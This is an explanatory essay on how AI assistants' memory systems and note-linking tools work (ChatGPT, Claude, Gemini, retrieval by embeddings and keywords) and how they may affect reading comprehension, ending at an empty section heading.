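# AI memory and summary tools for readers, and their effects on how people read

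## What are AI memory and summary tools, and what does reading well involve?

AI memory and summary tools record what a person has said, saved or noted, and produce short versions of long texts. The best known are the chat assistants ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic). All three now keep memories from one conversation to the next, as the technology journalist Andrew Grush (2026) describes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*. Smaller reading and note-taking apps do similar work on documents the user has collected.

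A reader might have several hundred notes on remote work, collected over two years: passages copied from articles, figures, records of talks with managers, and half-formed opinions of her own. She opens a new forty-page paper on hybrid offices, where staff work some days at home and some at their desks. A tool can link the paper to her notes, which gives her more to think about while she reads. For example, it might place a section on training new staff beside a note from last spring, in which a manager complained that recruits working from home had stopped asking questions. The tool can also give her less to read by summarising the paper in ten lines, which she may read before the paper or instead of it.

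### The machinery in outline

Both services usually rest on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model also learns many facts during training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, distinguishes this built-in knowledge from the text that a model receives during a conversation. A general fact about the history of office work may come from training, but the model can only get her notes from the conversation, because nobody trained it on them.

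That text has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, counts the model's own response toward the total and compares the window to working memory. Companies measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic puts the limit for its flagship models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, which has more than 200,000 words. Her notes would probably fit, since even at five hundred words a day, two years of notes come to 365,000 words. But a new conversation starts without the text of the last one. The program also sends the whole window through the model again at every turn, so each question costs more as the window fills.

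Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. It works much like note-taking. The model writes a short note during one conversation, and the app inserts that note into the context window at the start of the next. The model itself does not change. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday, and when they open a new conversation on Thursday, the note is there before they type anything.

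In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, the essayist David Gaertner (2026) objects to companies marketing this as "being known". Gaertner argues that the system accumulates a log, which contains its interpretation of what the person said more than what the person actually said. When a tool uses such a log to link a new paper to a reader's earlier note, it connects the paper to a paraphrase of her view, which may contain none of the note's original wording.

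### Three kinds of tool

General assistants with memory store broad information about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which introduced a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes memory as a way to learn a user's preferences, projects and constraints. In one of its demonstrations, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check what fits. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger for the camera, housing and flashes the diver already owns. Such an assistant could likewise store the facts that our reader studies remote work and distrusts surveys run by employers, and could tailor its account of the hybrid paper to them. It would not have her several hundred notes unless she had pasted or uploaded them.

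Reading apps that search a reader's saved library use the documents themselves. When she opens a paper or asks a question, the app searches her collection for relevant passages, often by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning), and shows them to her or passes them to a model. *The Semantic Reader Project* (Lo, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, CiteSee, a prototype that changes the colour of a paper's citations when they point to work the reader has already saved or read.

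A model can also maintain a collection of notes. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) complains that tools that search files afresh for every question never build anything up. If a question draws on five documents, the model has to find the same fragments each time. Karpathy's alternative has three layers: a folder of original sources that the model never alters, a set of interlinked pages that the model writes, and a file of instructions on how to organise them. If our reader added the hybrid paper to such a collection, the model would write a summary page, revise her existing pages on, say, mentoring and office rents, and mark where new findings contradict old ones. Karpathy estimates that a single source may affect ten to fifteen pages. The user rarely writes any of them, and instead chooses sources, asks questions and thinks about what the material means. One commenter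 who liked the pattern asked how to stop repeated updates from removing nuance or turning the model's mistakes into settled fact.

The categories overlap, since ChatGPT also accepts uploaded files, but the tools still differ in who wrote the text they store. A saved library contains our reader's own sentences and those of authors she has read, while an assistant's memory, or a collection that a model maintains, contains mostly the model's sentences.

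### Trails and card indexes

The idea predates the software. In *As We May Think*, an essay published in July 1945, the American engineer Vannevar Bush complained that libraries file each item in one place, under a letter or a number, while the mind moves by association. He imagined a desk called the memex that would hold a person's books, records and letters on microfilm. Its essential feature was that the owner could link two items. With both on screen, he would tap a key, and from then on he could call up either item from the other.

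In Bush's example, the machine's owner wonders why the short Turkish bow apparently outdid the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, adds a side trail through textbooks on elasticity, and inserts a page of his own analysis. He makes every link himself, and the machine stores the trail. Several years later, a friend mentions how people resist innovations. The owner brings up the whole trail, because the Europeans never adopted the better bow, and copies it for the friend.

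The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) did something similar on paper. Between the early 1950s and 1997, he filled some 90,000 cards, gave each a fixed number, and wrote on many of them the numbers of other cards, often from distant subjects. A sample count suggests around 50,000 such references. Luhmann read with the cards in mind, asking how a book might fit with what was already on them, and in the evenings turned the day's rough notes into cards. Maintaining the cards took a lot of time. A card that no other card referred to was effectively lost, but one with many connections could lead Luhmann to ideas he was not looking for.

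Karpathy names the memex as an ancestor and says that Bush could not solve the problem of who does the maintenance, but that a language model now can. His argument depends on the premise that the tedious part of keeping such a collection is the bookkeeping, not the reading or thinking. That seems right for updating an index or repairing a broken reference, but it is less obvious for choosing links. To decide which old card a new one belonged with, Luhmann had to recall the old card, compare the two and work out how they were related. A tool that proposes the link spares our reader the search, and may spare her the comparison too. How much she would lose as a result depends on what happens in a reader's mind when she understands a text.

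### Textbase and situation model

In the most influential account of this, the psychologist Walter Kintsch argued that readers represent a text at more than one level. Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the idea in *Comprehension* with two sentences from a lesson on the heart. According to the first, blood passes down from the atria to the ventricles through gaps in the walls between them. According to the second, these gaps are called valves because, like trapdoors, they open only one way.

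A reader who takes in both sentences and connects them correctly has a textbase, a mental record of the text's statements and how they relate. She could repeat the sentences and report that they were about valves, but she may still be unable to work out anything about how a heart functions. For that she needs a situation model, an understanding of what the text describes, which she builds by joining its statements to what she already knows. Here it would be something like a diagram of a heart in two halves, each with an upper chamber, a lower chamber and a one-way door between them. With this model she can work out things the sentences don't mention, such as that some blood flows back into the upper chamber if a valve fails to shut.

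Building the model doesn't always feel like work. Kintsch and Rawson give another pair of sentences, in which a turtle sits on a log and a fish swims under the log. Most people immediately understand that the turtle is above the fish, without having to reason it out, because they know about turtles, logs and water. Readers who lack the relevant knowledge can't form such a picture.

Experimental evidence supports treating the two levels as distinct. Richter and Singer (2017) cite a story in which a bear is older than a hawk and the hawk is older than a wolf. Afterwards, people confirm that the bear was older than the wolf faster and more accurately than they confirm either sentence they actually read. A mental line-up of the animals by age can explain this, since the bear and the wolf are furthest apart in it, but a record of the statements alone cannot. Researchers still use Kintsch's scheme.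 *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* (2025) uses it as the framework for testing students who can decode the words on a page but have trouble understanding them.

Suppose the hybrid paper reports that teams in a trial came to the office on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and that their new recruits asked more questions on those days. Our reader can remember these as two separate facts. If she also recalls the manager's complaint from last spring, she may conclude, even if the paper doesn't say so, that the gain comes from having experienced colleagues within reach, and that letting everyone choose their own days might lose it. A linking tool is most useful here, because it can supply the prior knowledge when she needs it. But she may not combine the two texts even with both in view. *Learning from texts*, which concerns how readers draw on earlier texts while reading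 a new one, cautions that people do not necessarily merge several texts into a single representation, and that inconsistent information is especially hard to merge.

The textbase also fades from memory faster than the situation model, as Wolfe and Bowdle (2024) point out in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*. They say that rereading, highlighting and rewriting notes mostly strengthen the textbase, while answering questions and explaining a problem strengthen the situation model. In a 2010 survey they cite, highlighting and looking over notes correlated with lower exam scores, and practice exams and explanation with higher ones, though struggling students may simply highlight more.

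A rich situation model can also be wrong, because readers bring mistaken beliefs to a text as well as sound ones. Wolfe and Bowdle warn that students may treat a personal anecdote as a refutation of research. Our reader's manager was only one person in one firm, so if the note affects how she reads everything about recruits, she may come away with a vivid understanding that the paper does not support. Reading well therefore requires both an accurate record of what the authors claimed and a working grasp of what it means.

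### Close reading, offloading and over-reliance

Close reading means going through the full text with sustained attention to its wording, details and argument. It is slow, and few people read everything that way, but it helps readers catch small details that matter. For example, the hybrid paper's main result might hold only for staff who joined in the past year, and this limitation might appear in half a sentence on page nineteen. A close reader would notice it and adjust her view of the result. Someone reading a ten-line summary could do so only if the summary included the limitation.

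Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for reducing mental work by using something outside the head, such as a note or a tool. Our reader has been doing this for two years by taking notes so that she doesn't have to remember everything. Luhmann called the card index a "second memory", and Bush described the memex in much the same way. So offloading is not in itself a sign of laziness. But it matters which work she hands over, because storing a figure is different from deciding what it implies for an argument.

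Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, or when the reader's own judgement would have been better. She over-relies on the summary if it omits the limitation on page nineteen and she repeats the result as though it covered all staff. She can also over-rely on a correct link. A tool might match the paper to a note because both mention Tuesdays, and she might accept that link when she would have remembered the manager's complaint if she had thought for a minute.

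Whether these tools serve her well depends on three effects. The first is on what she understands after using a link or a summary, in particular whether she can explain why the trial turned out as it did and say where the result would not apply. The second is on what she retains, which has to be tested days or weeks later, because a textbase that seems solid ten minutes after reading may be largely gone by then. The third is on what she chooses to read. A summary can lead her to read the paper or to skip it, and links can draw her towards texts that resemble the ones she already has. A tool can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, she might understand this paper less well from its summary but use the hours she saved to find two others she would never have opened.

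## How does an AI assistant remember its user?

An assistant's memory is easy to move to another assistant because it is ordinary text that an app inserts into the context window. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Quoting claude.com/import-memory* (2026) that Anthropic's feature for importing memories into Claude is just a prompt. The user pastes it into the old assistant, gets a list of its stored memories, and copies the list into Claude.

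Products differ in how they write this text and how they choose what goes into the window. Most assistants now combine at least two of the four main designs.

### Facts saved on request

In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory, a list of facts that the company calls saved memories. The model added an entry during a conversation when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember that they were travelling to Singapore in July. Users could read the list and delete entries.

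If our reader told ChatGPT to remember that she distrusts surveys run by employers, it would store that in roughly those terms, but it would probably store nothing if she only complained about one such survey while asking about something else. OpenAI later compared the system to a person who takes a few notes and forgets everything else.

Saved facts also go out of date. According to OpenAI's help pages, a saved memory stays until the user deletes it, so the line about Singapore would still be there in September. On the same pages, OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything the user always wants ChatGPT to remember, because ChatGPT's other kind of memory changes without warning.

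### A profile written in the background

OpenAI added that other kind in April 2025, with a process it calls dreaming. A program goes through the user's past chats in the background and writes a summary of what seems useful, without waiting for a request. The summary can now include remarks the user made in passing.

Willison extracted his own profile that May by asking ChatGPT to print it word for word. It covered the programming languages he used, his cooking experiments and his fondness for pelicans, and described him as often checking facts against other sources. It also held statistics, including the average length of his messages and the share of recent ones (25%) that counted as "good interaction quality". Johann Rehberger, who investigated the mechanism, concluded that ChatGPT inserted this summary at the start of every new chat, whether or not it was relevant.

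When Willison asked ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, its memory of earlier chats led it to add a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives. The sign did no harm, but he also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because the model already had his location from earlier chats. He complained that he could no longer tell what was shaping an answer.

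In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around dreaming, which had previously only supplemented the list. The profile is now continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Dreaming also revises entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Some people preferred the list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objects that saved memories had worked as fixed instructions and that the change had been very disruptive.

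OpenAI judges a memory system by three tests. The first is whether ChatGPT carries useful facts into later chats. The second is whether it follows preferences and constraints, for example by suggesting only meat-free recipes to someone who once said they were vegetarian. The third is whether it stays current. ChatGPT fails this test if it recommends restaurants in Singapore to someone who has already flown home from a trip there.

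The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT scored 41.5% on factual recall with the 2024 memory system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the new one. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and for staying current from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These are large gains, but the new system still fails about one in six factual questions and about a quarter of the others. OpenAI's published examples concern camera equipment, hotels and takeaway food. None requires ChatGPT to recall why a user holds an opinion, which our reader would need when a new paper bears on an old note.

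### Searching the original chats

Claude's memory originally had the opposite design. When Shlok Khemani analyzed it in September 2025, each conversation began without a user profile. Instead, the model had two tools, one for searching past conversations and one for fetching recent ones by date. Willison confirmed this by asking Claude to list its tools. He liked the design because every search appeared on screen, so he could see when the model was drawing on an old chat.

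Search returns the chat itself, so it preserves the user's wording, but something has to prompt the search. If our reader asked Claude what she had said in spring about new recruits, it could find the conversation and quote her. But if she had forgotten the conversation and asked for help with the hybrid paper, Claude might never search for it. A profile is always present, but it may have reduced that conversation to "interested in remote work".

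Claude's memory began as search alone, but Anthropic soon added stored notes, which made it more like ChatGPT's. That same month, the company gave Team and Enterprise customers a memory summary that Claude writes from past chats and that users can read and edit. Each project has its own memory, so that client work, for instance, does not leak into unrelated planning. Anthropic's lesson for users also describes stored notes of this kind.

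Le Chat, the assistant from the French company Mistral, also mixes the two approaches. *Make Memory work for you* (Mistral AI, 2025) describes a system that saves information automatically but shows the user each time it uses a memory, with a link to the source. In one case, a user asked about a legal policy weeks after uploading a PDF, and Le Chat directly retrieved the relevant section. Such a link would let our reader check a remembered claim against what she wrote.

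### Email, photos and other accounts

A fourth design draws on records the user never meant for an assistant. Google's Personal Intelligence, an optional Gemini feature launched in January 2026, connects the assistant to a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history.

Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's context window of a million tokens by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", which means finding the pieces that matter for a question and condensing them until they fit. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, the model searches recent emails for the booking, then searches past restaurant reservations for evidence of what the user likes. It may also draw on photos, earlier Gemini chats and saved places before it writes its recommendations. The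 search relies partly on embeddings, and the original data stays where it was.

In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the writer describes standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing the family minivan's tyre size. Gemini found suitable tyres, suggested an all-weather set because Google Photos held pictures of road trips to Oklahoma, and read the number plate from another photo.

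But an inbox is a poor guide to a person's tastes, because a receipt records a purchase but not the reason for it. Google gives the example of a parent who has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course but dislikes golf and goes because their son plays. Venkatachary lists similar mistakes. The model may infer a love of heavy metal from concert tickets the user bought for a brother. It may recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It sometimes confuses a mother with a grandmother, or treats a future deadline as past. It also doesn't always follow corrections, so a user who has said they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google also warns of "tunnel vision", in which one known interest dominates an unrelated answer.

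An AI assistant could easily misread our reader in this way. She distrusts employers' surveys but probably has dozens of them in her inbox, and a system that counted them might infer that she relies on them.

### What a stored note leaves out

Three of these designs condense text at some point, which can easily lose small qualifying words. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), which proposes a memory that keeps every conversation in full, collects evidence of this. In one experiment, researchers planted four facts in each of 50 long conversations and had a model condense the conversation every 40 turns. A typical fact was a programmer's instruction to use type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) everywhere. The summary kept the type hints but dropped "everywhere". A system working from such summaries reproduced the planted facts exactly 14% of the time, compared with 89.5%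 for one that searched stored text.

In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Alex Kwon found that condensing memories can also remove expressions of doubt, such as "probably" and "reportedly", so that a model later acts on tentative reports as if they were facts.

Someone who says "I am working at Corvida" suggests that the job may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" presents it as settled. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) asked models to write memory notes from pairs of statements that differed only in this way. In 210 of 381 pairs, the three main models changed "is working" to "works" and left the matching "works" alone. They never changed only "works" to "is working". The same one-way change appeared in all eleven models tested and in three memory systems that developers can add to their products. One of these systems,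 mem0, also removed "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes.

A later model sees only the note, so the researchers tested whether the lost wording changes what the model does. Three models read eight-month-old notes and estimated how likely each fact was to still be true. On a hundred-point scale, their estimates were 16 to 32 points lower for "is working" than for "works". In another test, a model could either act on a note or check with the user first. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, acted without asking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, Kimi K2.6 showed the reverse, and the verb made no difference for several others. The stored notes clearly lose the distinction, but the effect on behaviour depends on which model reads them.

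Most of these sentences were invented, and the loss was less common in real ones. When Panthi and colleagues took statements from existing collections of conversations, the main models flattened about a sixth to a third of comparable cases. The researchers also counted how often a model acted without checking, but not how often that was a mistake.

Telling models to preserve the tense helped some and made others worse. Keeping the user's original sentence beside the condensed note worked better. With free-text notes, GLM-5.2 treated the two versions of a fact almost alike, but with records that included the original words, it again checked more often when the user had said "is working".

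The study dealt with jobs, cars and lodgings, but a reader's opinions seem at least as vulnerable to distortion. Suppose our reader types, "I'm leaning towards the view that fixed office days help recruits." The assistant might save this as "The user believes fixed office days help recruits." Six months later, it could compare the hybrid paper with a firm belief she never held.

### Testing memory

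LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is the test of assistant memory that researchers cite most often. An assistant receives a long history of conversations and then answers questions about them. Some questions require recalling a single fact, while others require combining several conversations, working out when something happened, or using the latest version of a fact that has changed. The assistant should also decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the information.

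One early comparison used 97 of these questions with short histories of three to six conversations. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, scored 0.918 when it read the whole history directly. ChatGPT, using the same model with its own memory, scored 0.577. According to Kfir and Kfir, the original researchers concluded that ChatGPT often recorded the right information at first but later altered it while compressing the history. The result is now out of date, because OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since it held only saved facts. Kfir and Kfir still relied on this result in November 2026 as their evidence on commercial assistants. OpenAI's 82.8% comes from a different set of questions, so it does not show how much of the gap between the two scores the company has closed.

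More recent experiments compare methods instead of products. In one that Kfir and Kfir describe, researchers kept the model and the search system fixed and changed only what the system stored. The system answered 67.4% of 500 LongMemEval questions correctly when it stored passages from the original conversations, and 45.4% when it stored facts that a model had extracted from them. But it was worse at declining questions it could not answer when it stored the original passages.

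A model may sometimes do better with a selection from the user's history than with all of it. Zep, a company that sells a memory system, reported that its own product scored 71.2% on LongMemEval, while GPT-4o scored 60.2% when it read complete histories of about 115,000 tokens. A good selection may help a model that would otherwise miss the relevant lines in so much text. The original LongMemEval study also found that extracted facts helped with questions that span several conversations, even though they hurt performance overall.

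LongMemEval's conversations are synthetic, which limits what it can show about real people. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses years of real Amazon reviews instead. Models had to predict how a customer would rate a product, rank products by likely interest, and write reviews and review titles as that customer would. On books, GPT-5 predicted ratings more accurately from the full history than from mem0's notes, with an average error of 0.33 stars against 0.42, but it ranked books slightly better with the notes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that all six memory methods they tried were still far from satisfying users. Guessing someone's taste in books is closer to our reader's situation than recalling the model of her camera, and the systems are much worse at it.

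### What the assistant has on our reader

Suppose our reader has talked to ChatGPT about remote work for two years but keeps her notes in a separate app. ChatGPT's profile of her would probably include her subject, her distrust of employers' surveys and her preferred answer length. It might include that she once discussed a manager who was worried about recruits. It probably wouldn't contain the manager's words or any notes she hadn't shared with ChatGPT. Gemini might find the manager's words if the manager had emailed them to her and she had connected Gmail.

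A user can inspect some of what an assistant remembers about her. ChatGPT's memory summary page lets her correct an entry or mark it "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI acknowledges that the page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Gemini is meant to indicate which emails or photos it used, and she can ask for more detail if it doesn't. Mikhail Parakhin recalled that the team behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, then hid them after users took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

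She can also limit what goes into the assistant's memory. ChatGPT and Gemini both offer temporary chats, and Google leaves connected apps off until the user turns them on. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has allowed projects with their own memory, which don't use memories saved outside the project or share anything with other chats. If she kept her remote-work conversations in one, ChatGPT would not bring her holiday plans into them.

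Deleting something is harder, because the same fact may be stored in several places. If our reader wanted ChatGPT to forget the manager's complaint, deleting the chat where she mentioned it might leave a saved memory behind. In its help pages, OpenAI tells users to remove the information from the memory summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The change can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

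## How does a tool link a new text to earlier notes?

An assistant's profile of our reader contains too little of her own writing to connect the hybrid paper to a particular note, so a linking tool uses the notes themselves. It has to quickly pick three or four out of several hundred. Most tools do this by retrieval. A fast search compares the new passage with every note, and the tool gives only the best matches to a language model, so the model can't link the passage to a note that the search missed.

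### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The software first cuts each document into short passages, because a forty-page paper covers too many subjects to compare usefully as a whole. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set the limit at 1,000 characters, about the length of a long paragraph. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the model on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, until paired texts get similar lists and unrelated texts get different ones.

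Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up. For a new passage *q* and a note *d*, the formula is:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

To get the top part, the program multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so that only their direction counts. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The tool can embed all the notes in advance, so when our reader opens a paper, it only has to embed the new passage and calculate the scores.

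Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, to keep the arithmetic short. According to a passage in the hybrid paper, new recruits asked more questions on days when their whole team was in the office. The passage's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Our reader has three notes that might be relevant to it.

| Note | Embedding | Sum | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's complaint: recruits working from home have stopped asking questions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
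| Office rota: which teams come in on which days | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 | 0.64 |
| Quiet starters: "Nobody junior spoke up in the open-plan room. They all messaged me that evening from home." | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |

All four arrows have a length of 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the division changes nothing.

If the tool has a cut-off of 0.5, it shows her the manager's complaint and the rota but not the note about quiet starters, the only one of the three that contradicts the paper. That note describes newcomers who kept silent in the office and asked their questions from home, but it uses different words from the paper, so it scores below a rota that contains nothing about questions. A high score means that two passages are similar, but a note is relevant only if it would change or sharpen what she makes of the paper.

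Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would bring the note back, but in a collection of several hundred it would also bring in many notes that are useless to her. Real systems face the same trade-off. Zahweh and colleagues tested a cut-off of 0.55 on 190 pairs of independently worded Wikipedia passages that contradict each other, and about 16% of the pairs scored below it. *Contradictions in Context* (2025), a study of health documents, found that the largest group of strongly conflicting documents scored only 0.2 to 0.4 on a similarity measure adjusted for diversity. Documents that cover the same medical concept at different dates or with different methods may conflict without matching closely.

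### Keywords and re-ranking

Keyword search is older and compares the words themselves. The usual formula, BM25, scores a note by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the note's length. It works well for surnames, product names and reference numbers, which embeddings can fail to distinguish. It would do no better with the note on quiet starters, because that note uses "junior" where the paper has "recruits" and "spoke up" where the paper has "asked questions".

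Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the two rankings, so a note can be found by ranking high in either. Some tools then add re-ranking, in which a model reads the new passage together with the best candidates and improves their order. One kind of re-ranker, a cross-encoder, scores the passage with one candidate at a time. Reading the two texts together gives it more information than comparing two lists of numbers, but it is at least 200 times slower by one measurement, which is too slow for searching a whole library. Another approach is to give a chat model a numbered list of candidates and ask it to sort them.

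Zahweh and colleagues compared two re-rankers, a chat model and a cross-encoder. On standard web-search questions, keyword search scored 49.1 out of 100 on a measure that rewards putting the most relevant passages near the top, and either re-ranker raised this to about 70.6. For questions about uploaded documents, embedding search alone put the passage with the answer in the top five for 89.0% of questions. The chat model raised this to 96.0%, but the cross-encoder lowered it to 76.8%. Re-ranking can therefore worsen good search results. It also cannot recover a note that the search did not return.

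### Four kinds of link

Our reader could want a link for at least four reasons. A note may share the paper's topic, support its claim, contradict it, or describe something analogous in another field. Suppose she once saved a note that young songbirds never learn to sing properly if they grow up out of earshot of adults. The birds are analogous to recruits who can't overhear experienced colleagues, and this may be the most interesting link in her collection.

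| Kind of link | Her note | Keyword or embedding search | A model that reads both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Office rota | Finds it | Recognises it |
| Support | Manager's complaint | Finds it if the wording is close, but can't label it as support | Usually recognises it |
| Contradiction | Quiet starters | Finds it if the wording is close, but can't label it as contradiction | Recognises many, misses some |
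| Analogy | Songbirds | Rarely finds it | Can propose it, if the note reaches the model |

Specifying the kind of link in a search request makes little difference. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) used three embedding models to search for arguments that either supported or attacked a claim. With the best model, 39.7% of the results were on the right subject but on the wrong side. Deleting words such as "supporting" from the request hardly changed the similarity scores. A re-ranker reduced that share of wrong-side results only to 38.5%.

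Sparacino and colleagues then retrained the model on arguments for and against the same claims, which cut these mistakes to 2%. But the retrained model gave too much weight to an argument's stance and too little to its subject. On another set of arguments, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong subject rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

Contradiction is hard to detect partly for a mathematical reason, which *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) explains with three sentences about a town. Two of them give its 2010 population as 1,200, in different words, and the third gives it as 1,400. A contradiction score should be high between the third sentence and each of the others, and low between the two that agree. Cosine similarity can't produce that pattern, because if two arrows both point almost the same way as a third, they also point almost the same way as each other.

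Banerjee and Usbeck tested their method on real corrections to Wikipedia. Each query paraphrased one version of a sentence, and the search had to rank the contradicting version above the one that agreed. Cosine similarity did this for 1.2% of queries. Adding a second term to the score raised this to 39.9%, the best result of the methods they tried. Their model describes each passage by a few "slots", each holding a value, and the second term grows when two passages fill the same slot with different values. On inspection, the model had mostly learned to detect which numbers a sentence mentions but not their size, so it treated 1,200 and 1,250 as conflicting just as much as 1,200 and 9,000. It would probably do little for the quiet starters, whose disagreement with the paper doesn't involve a number.

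A language model that reads both texts does better. Zahweh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which recognised 67.4% of the Wikipedia contradictions (75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required some reasoning). The whole system, which applies the similarity cut-off first, would have caught 59.5%. A current model might well do better, but it still couldn't assess the pairs that the cut-off had removed.

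Analogies are hard to find by search because the two notes may share almost no vocabulary, as with songbirds and office rotas. A tool could skip the search and have a model compare the paper with all of our reader's notes, which would probably fit in a large context window. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model that read an entire small collection gave better answers than one that searched it (4.38 against 4.08 out of five), but gave worse answers than the searching model as the collections grew.

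Readwise, a company that makes software for saving and rereading highlights, has a feature called Themed Connections that comes closer to linking notes by analogy. Each week, it sends users a batch of their own highlights from different sources on a single theme, such as "Stillness Beats Rumination" (Homsi, 2025, *Reader Public Beta Update #13*). Homsi quotes delighted users, including someone writing a dissertation who found quotations they had missed. These responses are encouraging, but they don't show how many of the connections were good.

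### Links that appear while she reads

Some tools look for links automatically. *Remembrance Agent* (Rhodes and Starner, 1996) describes an early one, built at the MIT Media Lab. It ran inside a text editor and searched the user's old email and notes, which it re-indexed every night, for anything related to what the user was typing or reading. The results appeared as a few single lines at the bottom of the screen, each with a score, and one key combination opened the full document. A user could have one line respond to the last 500 words on the screen and another to the last ten, so that the results reflected both the general subject and a passing tangent.

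The program matched texts by how often words occurred in both, a cruder method than comparing embeddings. This worked better than one might expect because the program searched the user's own collection. When an AI researcher wrote about "agents", it suggested papers on software agents, while a chemist who used the same word would have got papers on solvents.

Rhodes and Starner also distinguished relevant suggestions from useful ones. When someone receives an email about ballroom dancing, an announcement of a dance held six months ago is highly relevant but useless. They concluded that no program could reliably tell when a document would be useful. Theirs would always make many poor suggestions, so ignoring one had to take almost no effort. They used no colours or alerts and changed the lines only every ten seconds or so. They also decided against showing a suggestion only when it passed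 a cut-off, because each new one would have drawn the user's eyes from the page. Short notes with one point each made the best suggestions, since the user could judge them from a single line.

At that stage, the program had only a few users, including some of its developers, and they had used it for about three months. After evaluating it and two successors, Rhodes and Maes (2000) reported that people retrieved and used more information with these tools than with an ordinary search engine. This finding doesn't show whether the extra information helps readers understand.

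H-MAPS is a recent version of the same idea for scientists. The program, which Nishikawa and Kato (2026), in *H-MAPS*, present, captures the screen about once a second, extracts the text, and builds three layers of memory from it:

- The local context covers the last few minutes. A small language model writes a summary each time the reader has gone through another 2,000 characters.
- The session context covers the paper so far. Every five minutes, the model combines up to ten of the latest local summaries.
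- The inferred profile describes the reader's long-term interests in a single text, which the model revises after each session summary.

Two kinds of behaviour trigger a search. If the screen barely changes for longer than expected from the reader's usual speed, the program treats this as a sign of deep interest and generates questions that broaden the subject, for example about rival methods. If the reader scrolls back to something from the last three minutes, the program treats this as a sign that they have forgotten a point and generates questions about definitions. In both cases, it then searches 14 million papers for answers and shows each question beside its results, so the reader can see why a paper is there.

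In the demonstration, Nishikawa and Kato gave the program two invented profiles and had it follow the same page of the same paper. It generated questions about speed for a specialist in language software and found papers on building such systems, while for a specialist in how people use computers it generated questions about trust and found papers on transparency. The published measurements cover only search accuracy and running time, and nobody tested the program with readers. Extra training improved the search score from 0.273 to 0.358, on a scale where 1 would mean that the right paper always came first. The whole process took about 12 seconds.

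H-MAPS links a text to other people's papers rather than to the reader's own notes, though nothing in its design would prevent someone from using it with a folder of notes. Its memory consists of summaries of what was on the screen, so if a reader stayed on one page because the phone rang, the program would record this as interest.

Other researchers would leave the linking to the reader. Xu and Signer (2026), in *Augmenting Scholarly Reading with Cross-Media Annotations*, propose a tool that lets a scholar drag a paragraph, picture or piece of video onto a highlighted phrase in a paper. The added item stays in the margin for the next reading. The tool resembles Bush's memex more than H-MAPS. Xu and Signer mention model-suggested links only as a later addition.

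### Links on request

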